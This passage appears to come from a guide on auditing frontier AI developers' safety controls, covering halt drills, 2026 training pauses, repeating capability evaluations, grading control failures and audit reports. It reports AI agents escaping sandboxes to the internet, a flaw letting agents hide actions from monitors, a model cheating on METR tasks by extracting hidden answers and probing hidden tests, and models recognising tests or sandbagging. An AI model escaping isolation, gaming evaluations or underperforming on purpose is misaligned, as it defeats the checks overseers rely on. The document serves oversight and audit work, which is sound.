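The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance sets reliability targets of 95 or 97.5 per cent for emergency diesel generators. Plants can check these targets because they start the generators regularly and can pool results from many similar ones. Developers could do something similar with the separate steps of a halt. The auditor could ring the officer at random hours 59 times in a year, taking a few minutes each time, and software could test the off switch every night. But a halt needs every step to work,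 and four steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time will all succeed only 81 per cent of the time. Testing steps separately also misses mistakes in the handovers, where the example developer lost its time.

A failed drill is much more informative than a clean one. If control 5 worked 95 per cent of the time, the auditor would have seen the late warning in only one drill in 20. Repeating the drill until it passes would discard this information, so the auditor should report every drill.

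### Three halts in 2026

Some developers stopped work in 2026, which gives auditors real events to examine. The table sets out what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about three halts. Details of the first come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its September post on Astra. Details of the second come from press reports of OpenAI's statements, in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

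| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity | An agent in training gained limited internet access on 20 September | A review on 23 July suggested that Claude had reached the internet during tests |
| Time to decide | "Immediately" for some work that ran code; not published for the training pause | About two and a half hours to stop the run, after a reviewer acknowledged the alert; not published for the wider pause | The same day, but about three months after the earliest incidents |
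| Scope | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run until 28 August | All other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | All cybersecurity evaluations, and later the riskier training environments |
| Restart conditions | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further red-teaming | Automatic blocking and stronger isolation internally; agreed practices for outside testers |
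| What an auditor still needs | The start date, who decided, and any limits set in advance | The alert's priority, the time of the wider decision, and proof of the repair | Restart dates, who approved them, and evidence that testers follow the practices |

The September halt can be compared with a written rule that OpenAI described in August. Under that rule, a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September the run did not stop automatically as expected, and Business Standard reported confusion about whether anybody should stop it. The halt took two and a half hours, five times the limit, but the published accounts do not show whether the alert had the priority that triggers the 30-minute limit. The alert record would show whether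 it did, and therefore whether the delay was a deviation.

The length of the wider pause is also unclear. The Tribune reports 11 days, ending on 1 October, counting from the day of the incident. But OpenAI said it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. An auditor would need the time of that decision, and server logs to establish when the other work stopped.

One of the September restart conditions was that OpenAI carry out more red-teaming before resuming. This condition is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could have met it whatever the testers found. The red-teaming was still useful. Teams of AI agents escaped from isolated environments and reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI then repaired. A better condition would have required OpenAI to test the repaired environments with a second team of agents and resume only if they found no way out.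 OpenAI may have run that test, and an auditor should ask for the result.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

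Anthropic's restart conditions are more detailed. For outside testers, they include a test environment with no internet access by default, a check before the evaluation in which the model tries to escape that environment, and monitoring that ends a run if the model leaves its permitted scope. But Anthropic asked testers to "commit" to these practices, so an auditor would have to inspect the testers' environments to find out whether the practices are followed.

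Anthropic had also stopped some work in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Its monitors and reviewers flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, and the company required each one to be repaired and certified again before training resumed on it. This is the easiest of the year's restart conditions to test, because the auditor can compare the date of each certificate with the date the environment went back into use.

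All these cases are good evidence that the companies can stop expensive work and sometimes will. They are weaker evidence that the companies would keep a promise to pause, because the decisions mostly followed incidents and relied on judgement, whereas a control like the example developer's has a fixed trigger and a deadline. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework.

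The auditor also needs a record of the occasions when a company could have paused but did not. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July. Some of these incidents were no doubt trivial, but an auditor should list them all and ask who considered a halt in each case and why they decided against it. Outsiders cannot make this list. The Los Angeles Times reported that California's Attorney General says OpenAI has not answered his office's detailed questions about such incidents.

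### When the pledge changes during the audit

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, narrowed that promise, replacing it with duties tied to competitors' conduct.

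An audit of the calendar year would therefore apply the old pledge to the first 54 days and the new one to the other 311. A model that crossed a threshold on 20 February would still fall under the old pledge, even if the deadline for responding came in March.

The auditor should look most closely at the weeks before the policy change, because a developer that sees a threshold approaching has a reason to move it. Anthropic was training Mythos Preview that month, and reports that it discarded three days of that training after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. This is not evidence of bad faith, and the company gave a general argument for the new policy. But an auditor would want to see when somebody first drafted the change, which test results the people who approved it had seen, and whether anyone raised the link between the training and the change.

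The audit report should also name the old pledge and give the date it ended. An unused control that a company deletes halfway through the year leaves no tests or deviations, so it could disappear from the next report without readers noticing.

By August, OpenAI was slowing its training, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's condition applies every day, so an auditor can test it without waiting for a threshold to be crossed. Each safeguard becomes a control with an owner and evidence. If one had lapsed for two weeks, Anthropic's argument would not rule out a pause during that period, and the auditor should ask who knew and whether anyone considered stopping.

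## Repeating capability evaluations as an audit test

The example developer's evaluation report, safety sign-off and 48-hour halt all depend on evaluation scores, so an error in a score can weaken all three. The auditor can check a score by repeating some or all of the evaluation, which is called reperformance.

Fully replicating a capability evaluation takes substantial time and computing power, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the forum's member AI companies. Assessors more often replicate only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

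### Four levels of repetition

The table lists four levels of repetition, roughly in order of cost. A transcript is the saved record of everything a model did in one run.

| Level | What it can detect | Access the auditor needs | What the developer must have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | Arithmetic errors, missing runs, results from another version | The grade of every run, and the evaluation plan | A log of all runs, and the rules for excluding any |
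| Regrade the transcripts | Wrong grades, cheating, refusals or crashes counted as failures | Transcripts, output files, reference answers and an expert | The grader's code or, for an AI grader, its version, prompt and settings |
| Rerun the same test | A lucky or selected result, undocumented settings, a faulty set-up | The model, computing time and the test environment | Weights, prompts, tools, safeguard settings, time limits and task versions |
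| Run new tests of the same capability | Narrow tests, leaked questions, weak elicitation | The model without its safeguards, specialists and perhaps weeks of work | Weights, and a definition of the capability |

Suppose the example developer has an autonomy test, which measures whether a model can finish long tasks without help. The capability threshold is 50 per cent, and one model's evaluation report gives a score of 38 out of 100 tasks. To recompute the score, the auditor counts the passes and compares the run log with the plan. If the log shows 112 runs, the auditor asks why the score leaves out 12 of them. If all 12 were passes, the full score would be 50 out of 112, or 45 per cent, which is still below the threshold.

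Regrading can start with the 62 failures, because a pass wrongly graded as a failure makes the model look less capable than it is. An expert would need 31 hours to regrade them at 30 minutes each. In the test with planted errors, the safety committee did not notice that refusals and crashed runs had been counted as failures. Both would be obvious to someone reading the transcripts.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) took the saved results of five AI agents on 108 professional tasks and reran the tasks' own grading code. Between two and nine recorded passes per agent turned out to be failures, and one or two recorded failures turned out to be passes. They also traced where each correct answer came from. GPT-5.6 Sol had no traceable computation behind 10 of its 21 passes, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5.

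Tracing can miss cheating too. Sediqin and colleagues inserted correct answers into runs that their check had cleared. The check then flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which the answer appeared without any source, but only 2 of the 45 in which a script had written it. A model that hides an invented answer inside a program would probably pass.

An undeserved pass on a dangerous-capability test overstates the model's capability, which is a safer mistake than understating it. The auditor should still correct it, because a developer that expects inflated scores may start to discount high scores that are accurate.

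### Keeping an evaluation repeatable

Sediqin and colleagues could not rerun the grading code offline for 11 of the 108 tasks, so they could not regrade those results for any agent. The Frontier Model Forum says replication may need a nearly identical model version and complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and that this is often difficult.

Developers may lose this material through routine changes. A team might delete old checkpoints to save storage, or the supplier of an AI grader might replace it with a newer version that marks the same answers differently. The example developer should therefore store the tested weights under their content hash, with the prompts, tools, settings and grader version in the same locked file. Transcripts are worth keeping for years, because Anthropic found three intrusions by its models into outside systems by searching old ones.

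An easy way to check the file is to ask an evaluator who did not work on the original test to repeat ten tasks using only the written record. If the evaluator has to ask a colleague which version of a tool to use, the record is incomplete. The auditor will often need to ask such questions too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

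Some tests cannot be repeated exactly even with good records. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. An auditor repeating one of these tests offline might get a lower score because the model has one fewer tool.

### When the auditor's score is 44 instead of 38

The auditor now runs the autonomy test on the same model, using 100 fresh tasks from the pool that supplied the developer's tasks. The model passes 44. To judge whether the difference matters, the auditor calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for each score, which is the range of true pass rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the limits as

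[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of tasks passed, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96.

| Run | Passed | Score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 38 of 100 | 38 per cent | 29 to 48 per cent |
| Auditor | 44 of 100 | 44 per cent | 35 to 54 per cent |
| Both together | 82 of 200 | 41 per cent | 34 to 48 per cent |

The six-point difference gives the auditor no reason to think the developer misreported its score, because two runs of the same model on 100 tasks each would differ by at least that much about four times in ten. But this is a weak check, because only a difference of about 14 points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

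The developer's interval stops just short of the 50 per cent threshold, but the auditor's extends to 54 per cent, so on the auditor's evidence alone the model could be at the threshold. A model with a true pass rate of exactly 50 per cent would score 44 or lower about 14 per cent of the time.

Pooling the two runs brings the upper limit back down to 48 per cent, but half of the pooled evidence is the result under audit. If the true rate is 44 per cent and the developer ran the test three times and reported the lowest score, it would report about 40 per cent on average, and pooling would carry that bias into the auditor's figure. The auditor should pool the runs only if pooling was planned in advance, both runs used the same version and settings, and the run log shows that the developer did not choose among several results. Even then, the report should give the auditor's own result next to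 the pooled one.

If those conditions do not hold, the auditor needs more tasks. If the true rate is 44 per cent, a run of about 270 tasks would have an even chance of putting the interval's upper limit below 50 per cent, and a run of about 540 would have an 80 per cent chance. The auditor should fix the number of tasks beforehand, because adding tasks until the interval falls below the threshold would be another way of choosing a result.

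The company's framework should also define when a score counts as below the threshold. If the rule is based only on the score, 38 and 44 both pass. If the upper limit must be below 50, the developer's run passes and the auditor's does not. A rule based on the upper limit is safer, and it gives the company a reason to run more tasks.

Using the same 100 tasks would have been a better check on the developer's report. Sediqin and colleagues ran one agent five times on 87 tasks and found that about 22 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest from differences between tasks. If the example developer's model behaved similarly, repeating the same tasks would produce a gap of at least six points less than one time in ten. New tasks are better for testing whether the score depends on the particular questions, for instance because some had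 leaked into the training data.

### Why honest repeats differ

AI agents can take different steps each time they attempt a task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a two-point improvement on these problems takes about nine runs of the whole set, and a one-point improvement about 36. An auditor who can afford only one repeat cannot confirm small differences between models.

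An agent's overall score can be fairly stable even when its results on individual tasks are not. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, but the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Most of the variation came from whether the agent finished the work, and much less came from the grading.

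Some models vary less between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received identical scores on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks across five runs. The auditor should therefore measure the variation for the model under audit, by repeating perhaps 20 tasks five times each, instead of using a figure from another model.

Developers can also give an outsider a different version of a model from the one they release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that the early version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic later released. The auditor should compare content hashes to check whether the versions match before trying to explain a gap in results.

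Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that evaluation results can also change with the order of the answer options, or with the choice between multiple-choice and open questions.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol estimates

Different scoring rules can produce much larger gaps between results than chance. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

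| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement.

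An auditor repeating a capability evaluation would need the developer's written rule on cheating by the model, and a record of which attempts the developer counted as cheating under it. If the developer wrote the rule after the first results, the auditor should report the score under each plausible rule. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so applying the same rule could still give a different result if the instructions had changed.

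Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure ordinary software work. It may be the wrong choice for a test of dangerous capabilities, since a model that breaks into the grading system has shown some hacking skill. The auditor should pass these cases to whoever evaluates cybersecurity, regardless of how they affect the original score.

### Faulty tasks and graders

Rerunning a test reproduces any faults in its tasks. Sediqin and colleagues cite automated audits of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that found graders rejecting correct solutions. Suppose the auditor reads the failed transcripts from both runs of the autonomy test and finds that 8 of the 100 tasks in each run were impossible to pass because their graders looked for a file in the wrong folder. Without those tasks, the pooled score rises from 41 to 45 per cent (82 of 184) and its upper limit from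 48 to about 52 per cent, so both runs' scores were too low even though they agreed with each other.

AI graders introduce other errors. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic has noted that they can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers and prefer their own developer's models. A grader might also mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful instructions.

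Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) describes a safety claim as "only as sound as the eval behind it". The paper is mainly about a model's tendency to cause harm, not its capabilities, but much of its advice would help an auditor testing either. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results.

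Anthropic also recommends tests in which a second AI model plays the user. Kumari explains that this lets conversations develop differently each time, which is more realistic than a fixed list of questions. An auditor therefore cannot repeat the test word for word. The auditor would need the second model's version and instructions, and enough conversations to compare overall rates instead of single answers.

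To check a grader, the auditor can have two experts mark a random sample of transcripts without seeing the grader's marks. If the grader disagrees with both experts mostly in one direction, the auditor can estimate how much it has raised or lowered the score. If the experts disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the grader, the scoring rules are probably too vague, and replacing the grader would not help.

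### Models that recognise a test

A repeat evaluation can also agree with the original because the model behaved unusually both times. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may do so more consistently than its researchers believe. The company also says a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on its own initiative or because people had instructed it to. If the model sandbags whenever it sees the test, the auditor's rerun will produce the same low score and appear to confirm it.

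Transluce found in August that models respond differently depending on who they infer is asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when they identified the user as an AI company employee. Some older models stated in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor who searches the reasoning for phrases such as "this is a test" may therefore find nothing even when the model has recognised the test.

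The auditor should read the developer's instructions to the model and run the test with different ones as well, in case the originals encouraged poor performance. The auditor can also rewrite half the tasks to look like a customer's ordinary work and compare the scores. With 100 tasks of each kind, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance, so this comparison would catch strong sandbagging but miss a mild form.

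Chiodo suggests sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not let evaluators anticipate problems. Such samples could show whether a model's behaviour matches its test results, but they cannot replace a test of whether it could help build a weapon, because few users will have asked it to.

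### Confirming a procedure and vouching for a conclusion

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, which examines the developer's own evaluation, from robustness assessment, in which outsiders choose different methods. Recomputing, regrading and rerunning are forms of confirmation. They can establish that a score is accurate without showing that the test measured the right thing. The forum gives the example of a biology test that might measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon.

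The auditor's wording should match the work. The statements below assume that each check came out well.

| Work done | What the auditor can state |
|---|---|
| Recomputed and regraded | The reported score follows from the recorded runs |
| Reran the test | An independent run gave a result consistent with the reported score |
| Ran new tests | Other tests of this capability also placed the model below the threshold |

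None of this work supports stating that the model lacks the capability. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. A statement about new tests should therefore name the model version, the tools and the number of hours specialists spent trying to draw out the capability.

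Sometimes a specialist has to judge the capability itself. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, even though it had no robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because METR stated this basis, readers can see that some of the evidence came from the company under evaluation. An auditor who repeats the judgement should attribute it to METR and not present it as a result of the reperformance.

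## Grading the failures found and reporting them

The example developer's auditor has found faults ranging from a waiver with no expiry date to a customer using an unreviewed model. The auditor grades them so that the board knows which matter most. The PCAOB defines three grades for financial audits, and a safety auditor could adapt them as follows.

| Grade | In a financial audit | Possible equivalent for model releases |
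|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect errors in the accounts in time | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect, in time, a release that breaks the framework |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of the board's safety committee |
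| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material error in time | A reasonable possibility that a model above a capability threshold will be released without the required safeguards and that nobody will stop it in time |

The grade applies to the control, not to each deviation. Seven late or missing sign-offs with one cause would be seven deviations but a single deficiency.

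### Likelihood and size

Severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss a failure and on how large that failure could be. "Reasonable possibility" is a low threshold for likelihood because it covers any chance that is more than remote. The SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), which contains an earlier version of the standard, quotes an accounting rule that describes a remote chance as a slight one. The auditor does not have to express the likelihood as a percentage.

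Severity does not depend on whether an error has occurred. If one clerk can both create a supplier and pay it, the company has a weakness even if the clerk is honest. Likewise, the example developer cannot lower a grade by pointing out that the five models that skipped the sign-off hurt nobody.

The size of a control failure is harder to judge in AI safety than in financial auditing. Financial auditors measure a possible error against the accounts, often starting from about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. The PCAOB also notes that a company can generally overstate a balance by no more than the amount it recorded, which limits the size of some errors. AI developers have no agreed total to measure against and no such limit.

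California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the alternative threshold as more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the conduct covered, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and evading the control of the developer or user.

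| Measure of size | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level of the model | Uses thresholds the developer has already set | Nobody knows the level of an untested model, and developers set different thresholds |
| Reach of the release | The auditor can count users in the server logs | A few staff running agents may create more risk than a million customers, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test |
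| Whether the developer can withdraw the model | Separates a hosted model from published weights, which nobody can recall | Withdrawal does not undo what users or agents have already done |
| Catastrophic risk under SB 53 | The same legal definition for every developer | Nobody can estimate the chance for one model, and a model that might kill 20 people would fall below the line |

The most workable choice is to set the size by capability and adjust it using the other measures. A model above a capability threshold would count as material even with 30 users, and a model just below one would count as material if the developer published its weights. The SB 53 definition is useful as a backstop. If a control failure could plausibly lead to a catastrophe of that kind, a small number of users should not lower the grade. But two developers with different thresholds could receive different grades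 for the same fault, so outsiders should not use the grades to rank companies.

When the measures conflict, the auditor can borrow another PCAOB test and consider whether prudent officials would be satisfied with the same assurance in their own affairs. A careful director who learned that any engineer could load a new model from storage and give it to colleagues would probably not be satisfied, whatever the model's score.

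### Major and minor faults in ISO audits

Auditors who certify management systems, for example against ISO/IEC 42001, grade failures without having to estimate their size. *Major nonconformity*, a page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the international definition, under which a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, for instance because there is significant doubt that effective process control is in place. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can also add up to a major one. Schellman, a firm that performs these audits, describes a minor nonconformity as a lapse in an existing procedure.

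By this test, one late sign-off at the example developer would be minor. All seven late sign-offs together would probably be major because they suggest a systemic failure. The missing gate on the internal service would probably be major too.

The ISO test suits process failures well, and auditors can apply it without estimating harm. But it can be too lenient about a single serious lapse. A developer whose system normally works could release one very dangerous model without review and receive a minor finding. An opinion on the website of European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, similarly argues that a company's failure to meet a requirement of the standard should count as major even if nobody can show that it affects the results, as it would have under the 2011 rules. For model releases, an auditor could use both tests and report the more severe result.

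### The example developer's grades

The two releases with valid waivers are not deviations, so the auditor grades only the weak rules that allowed the waivers. Each finding has its own grade below.

| Finding | Why it could recur | How much it could let through | Grade alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate misses two routes, and 7 of 57 releases had no timely sign-off or waiver | Staff still use both routes | Any model, though the year's highest cybersecurity score was 24 per cent against a threshold of 30 | Significant deficiency |
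| A vice-president told staff to release a model before sign-off | Nothing stops him from doing it again | Any model he sponsors | Significant deficiency |
| The committee missed 3 of the 5 planted errors that were large enough to change its decision | It does not ask how evaluators ran a test | Errors of up to 18 points | Significant deficiency |
| In the drill, access ended after 52 hours instead of 48 | Staff doubt the first result, and the officer has no deputy | Extra hours of access to a dangerous model | Significant deficiency |
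| A release engineer can enter sign-offs | He still has the right | Any model, but see the compensating control below | Deficiency |
| Waivers need no expiry date or approved reason | The rule has not changed | Weeks of use without approval, but with the officer's and the board's knowledge | Deficiency |

The engineer's access would deserve a more severe grade without a compensating control, which is another control that limits the damage when the first one fails. The registry e-mails the committee's chair whenever somebody enters a sign-off. When the auditor had the engineer enter a false one, the chair questioned it within an hour. A compensating control counts only if it is precise enough, and this one would catch any false sign-off as long as the chair reads her e-mail. The auditor's own check of the year's approvals does not count as a compensating control, because the auditor is not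 part of the company's controls.

The auditor then has to consider the findings together. Under the PCAOB standard, several deficiencies that affect the same part of the accounts can combine into a material weakness. At the example developer, the top four findings all affect the objective of keeping a dangerous model from reaching anyone without safeguards. They also weaken the controls that would limit each other's effects. The first finding fell below the top grade because no model had scored above 24 per cent, but the committee could have missed an error that turned a true 42 into a reported 24. If such a model got out, the halt might come late. Together, the four findings are a material weakness.

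The PCAOB lists four indicators of a material weakness, which a safety auditor could adapt:

- Fraud by senior management, even if the amount is small. A safety equivalent would be an executive who falsified an approval or lied to the auditor about one. The example developer's vice-president says he doesn't remember the phone call about early access, which is not enough to establish either.
- A corrected set of accounts. A developer might withdraw a published safety report because its results were wrong.
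- A material error that the auditor found and the company's own controls would have missed. The auditor found the five unlogged releases, but none of their recorded scores crossed a threshold.
- Ineffective oversight by the board's audit committee. Here the auditor would ask what the directors did when the June waiver appeared as one line in an annex.

### If the early-access model had crossed a threshold

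Suppose the model that one customer received without a sign-off had scored 36 per cent on the cybersecurity test, which the evaluators ran 16 days after access began. The first finding would then be a material weakness on its own. The score would show that materially dangerous models can reach customers through the unguarded routes, which increases the size of a possible failure. The grade would not depend on whether the customer had done anything harmful with the model.

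The likelihood also looks worse once such models exist. If the developer released three of them in a year and each had the same 12 per cent chance of skipping a timely sign-off, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (50/57)^3 = 0.33

or about one in three. The true figure could be lower if staff take more care with powerful models, or higher because exceptions cluster before important launches.

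The company might argue that its monitoring would have caught any misuse by the customer, so the auditor sends 20 dangerous requests through a dummy account on the early-access server. The monitor flags 13, and an analyst opens the first alert after 31 hours. The company would probably notice a customer who kept making such requests within a day or two. That is a reasonable defence for a model below the threshold, where a single answer is unlikely to do much damage. For a model above it, the seven missed requests could be enough to cause serious harm, and 31 hours is long compared with the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. The monitoring therefore doesn't compensate for the failure in the customer's case. It also can't compensate for the four unlogged internal deployments, because it doesn't cover the internal service.

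A stricter auditor might have given the gate's failure the most severe grade without waiting for a score of 36. The PCAOB counts activity expected in future periods as well as activity in the current one, and developers expect their next models to be more capable. That argument is persuasive if the company's own forecasts show a model reaching the threshold within a year.

### Opinions and who hears them

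In a financial audit, the auditor must report material weaknesses in writing to management and the audit committee, and significant deficiencies to the audit committee. The auditor must also tell management about lesser deficiencies. Shareholders normally learn only about material weaknesses, so a company has a strong reason to argue for a less severe grade. Most companies that had to correct their accounts had not reported a material weakness beforehand.

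An audit opinion can take four forms:

- An unqualified opinion states that the controls were effective in all material respects.
- A qualified opinion states the same "except for" a specified problem. Under ISAE 3000, it is suitable when the problem is material but confined to one area.
- An adverse opinion states that the controls were not effective.
- A disclaimer states that the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion.

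The PCAOB requires an adverse opinion, not a qualified one, when a control audit finds even one material weakness. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must withdraw or disclaim an opinion, and a disclaimer must still describe any material weakness already found.

The example developer should get an adverse opinion, because its problems affect the sign-off, the gate and the halt. If the only fault had been the missing gate on the internal service, a safety auditor working under ISAE 3000 could reasonably have given a qualified opinion. The exception in a qualified opinion belongs in the first paragraph, so that readers see it as easily as the favorable findings.

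The auditor's report would contain at least the following.

| Part of the report | What it would state for the example developer |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The version of the framework in force, the five controls and the agreed definitions of a deviation |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December, with the date of any change to the framework |
| Scope | The servers and records compared, the dangers for which the auditor tested the committee's precision, and anything the company withheld |
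| Exceptions | All seven deviations with dates, routes and causes, including the two conflicting accounts of the early access; the two waivers, listed separately; and the control that operated only in a drill |
| Opinion | Adverse, with the definition of a material weakness and a description of this one |
| Management's response | The company's explanation and repair plan, marked as untested |

If the report lists every exception, whatever its grade, there is much less to gain from bargaining over grades. The last row needs care because readers can mistake a promised repair for a completed one. The PCAOB requires auditors to disclaim an opinion on what management says about corrections made after the audit date.

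The scope should also cover how the auditor did the work. For example, after the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the volume of material had forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### Retesting a repair

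Suppose the example developer puts the gate on every server in January. The auditor can repeat the six dummy tests on each route in a day or two, then check that nobody has changed the gate since. This would show that the design now works.

Staff habits take longer to test. The PCAOB asks for evidence that controls have worked for "a sufficient period of time" but does not specify a length. One way to choose the period is to calculate how likely the old process would be to produce the same result by chance. If 12 per cent of releases still went out without a valid approval, ten clean releases in a row would happen 27 per cent of the time. The company would need 23 in a row to bring that below 5 per cent, which would take about five months at its usual pace. A vice-president's willingness to override the committee is even harder to retest, because he may behave well while he knows the auditor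 is watching.

The seven deviations stay in the report for the year they happened, and the retest goes in the next year's report. An annual audit could leave many months between the deviations and the retest. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have announced a joint service with quarterly retesting, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Quarterly retesting seems more suitable for a company that releases a model every week.

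### Who may publish the findings

An adverse opinion is of little use to outsiders if the company can keep it private. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* then reported, citing two unnamed people, that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies reportedly worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals.

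Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Even narrower restrictions can keep many findings from the public. Transluce has editorial control under its agreement with OpenAI, but may not publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use. Under the same restriction, the example developer's auditor might have to leave at least four of the seven deviations out of the public report. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, so the restriction affects the public more than the company's overseers.

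Under Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. An auditor on those terms could not report the partnerships manager's account of the phone call without the company's agreement.

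Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also said they had weighed the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

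Companies have legitimate reasons to delay or withhold some details. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but an attacker can't use a missing sign-off from March. An opinion article in the Financial Express proposes a fair division of responsibility, in which evaluators would control their conclusions, companies could correct factual errors, and an independent security expert would decide what to withhold. The public version would record any material disagreement.

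### The auditors' own interests

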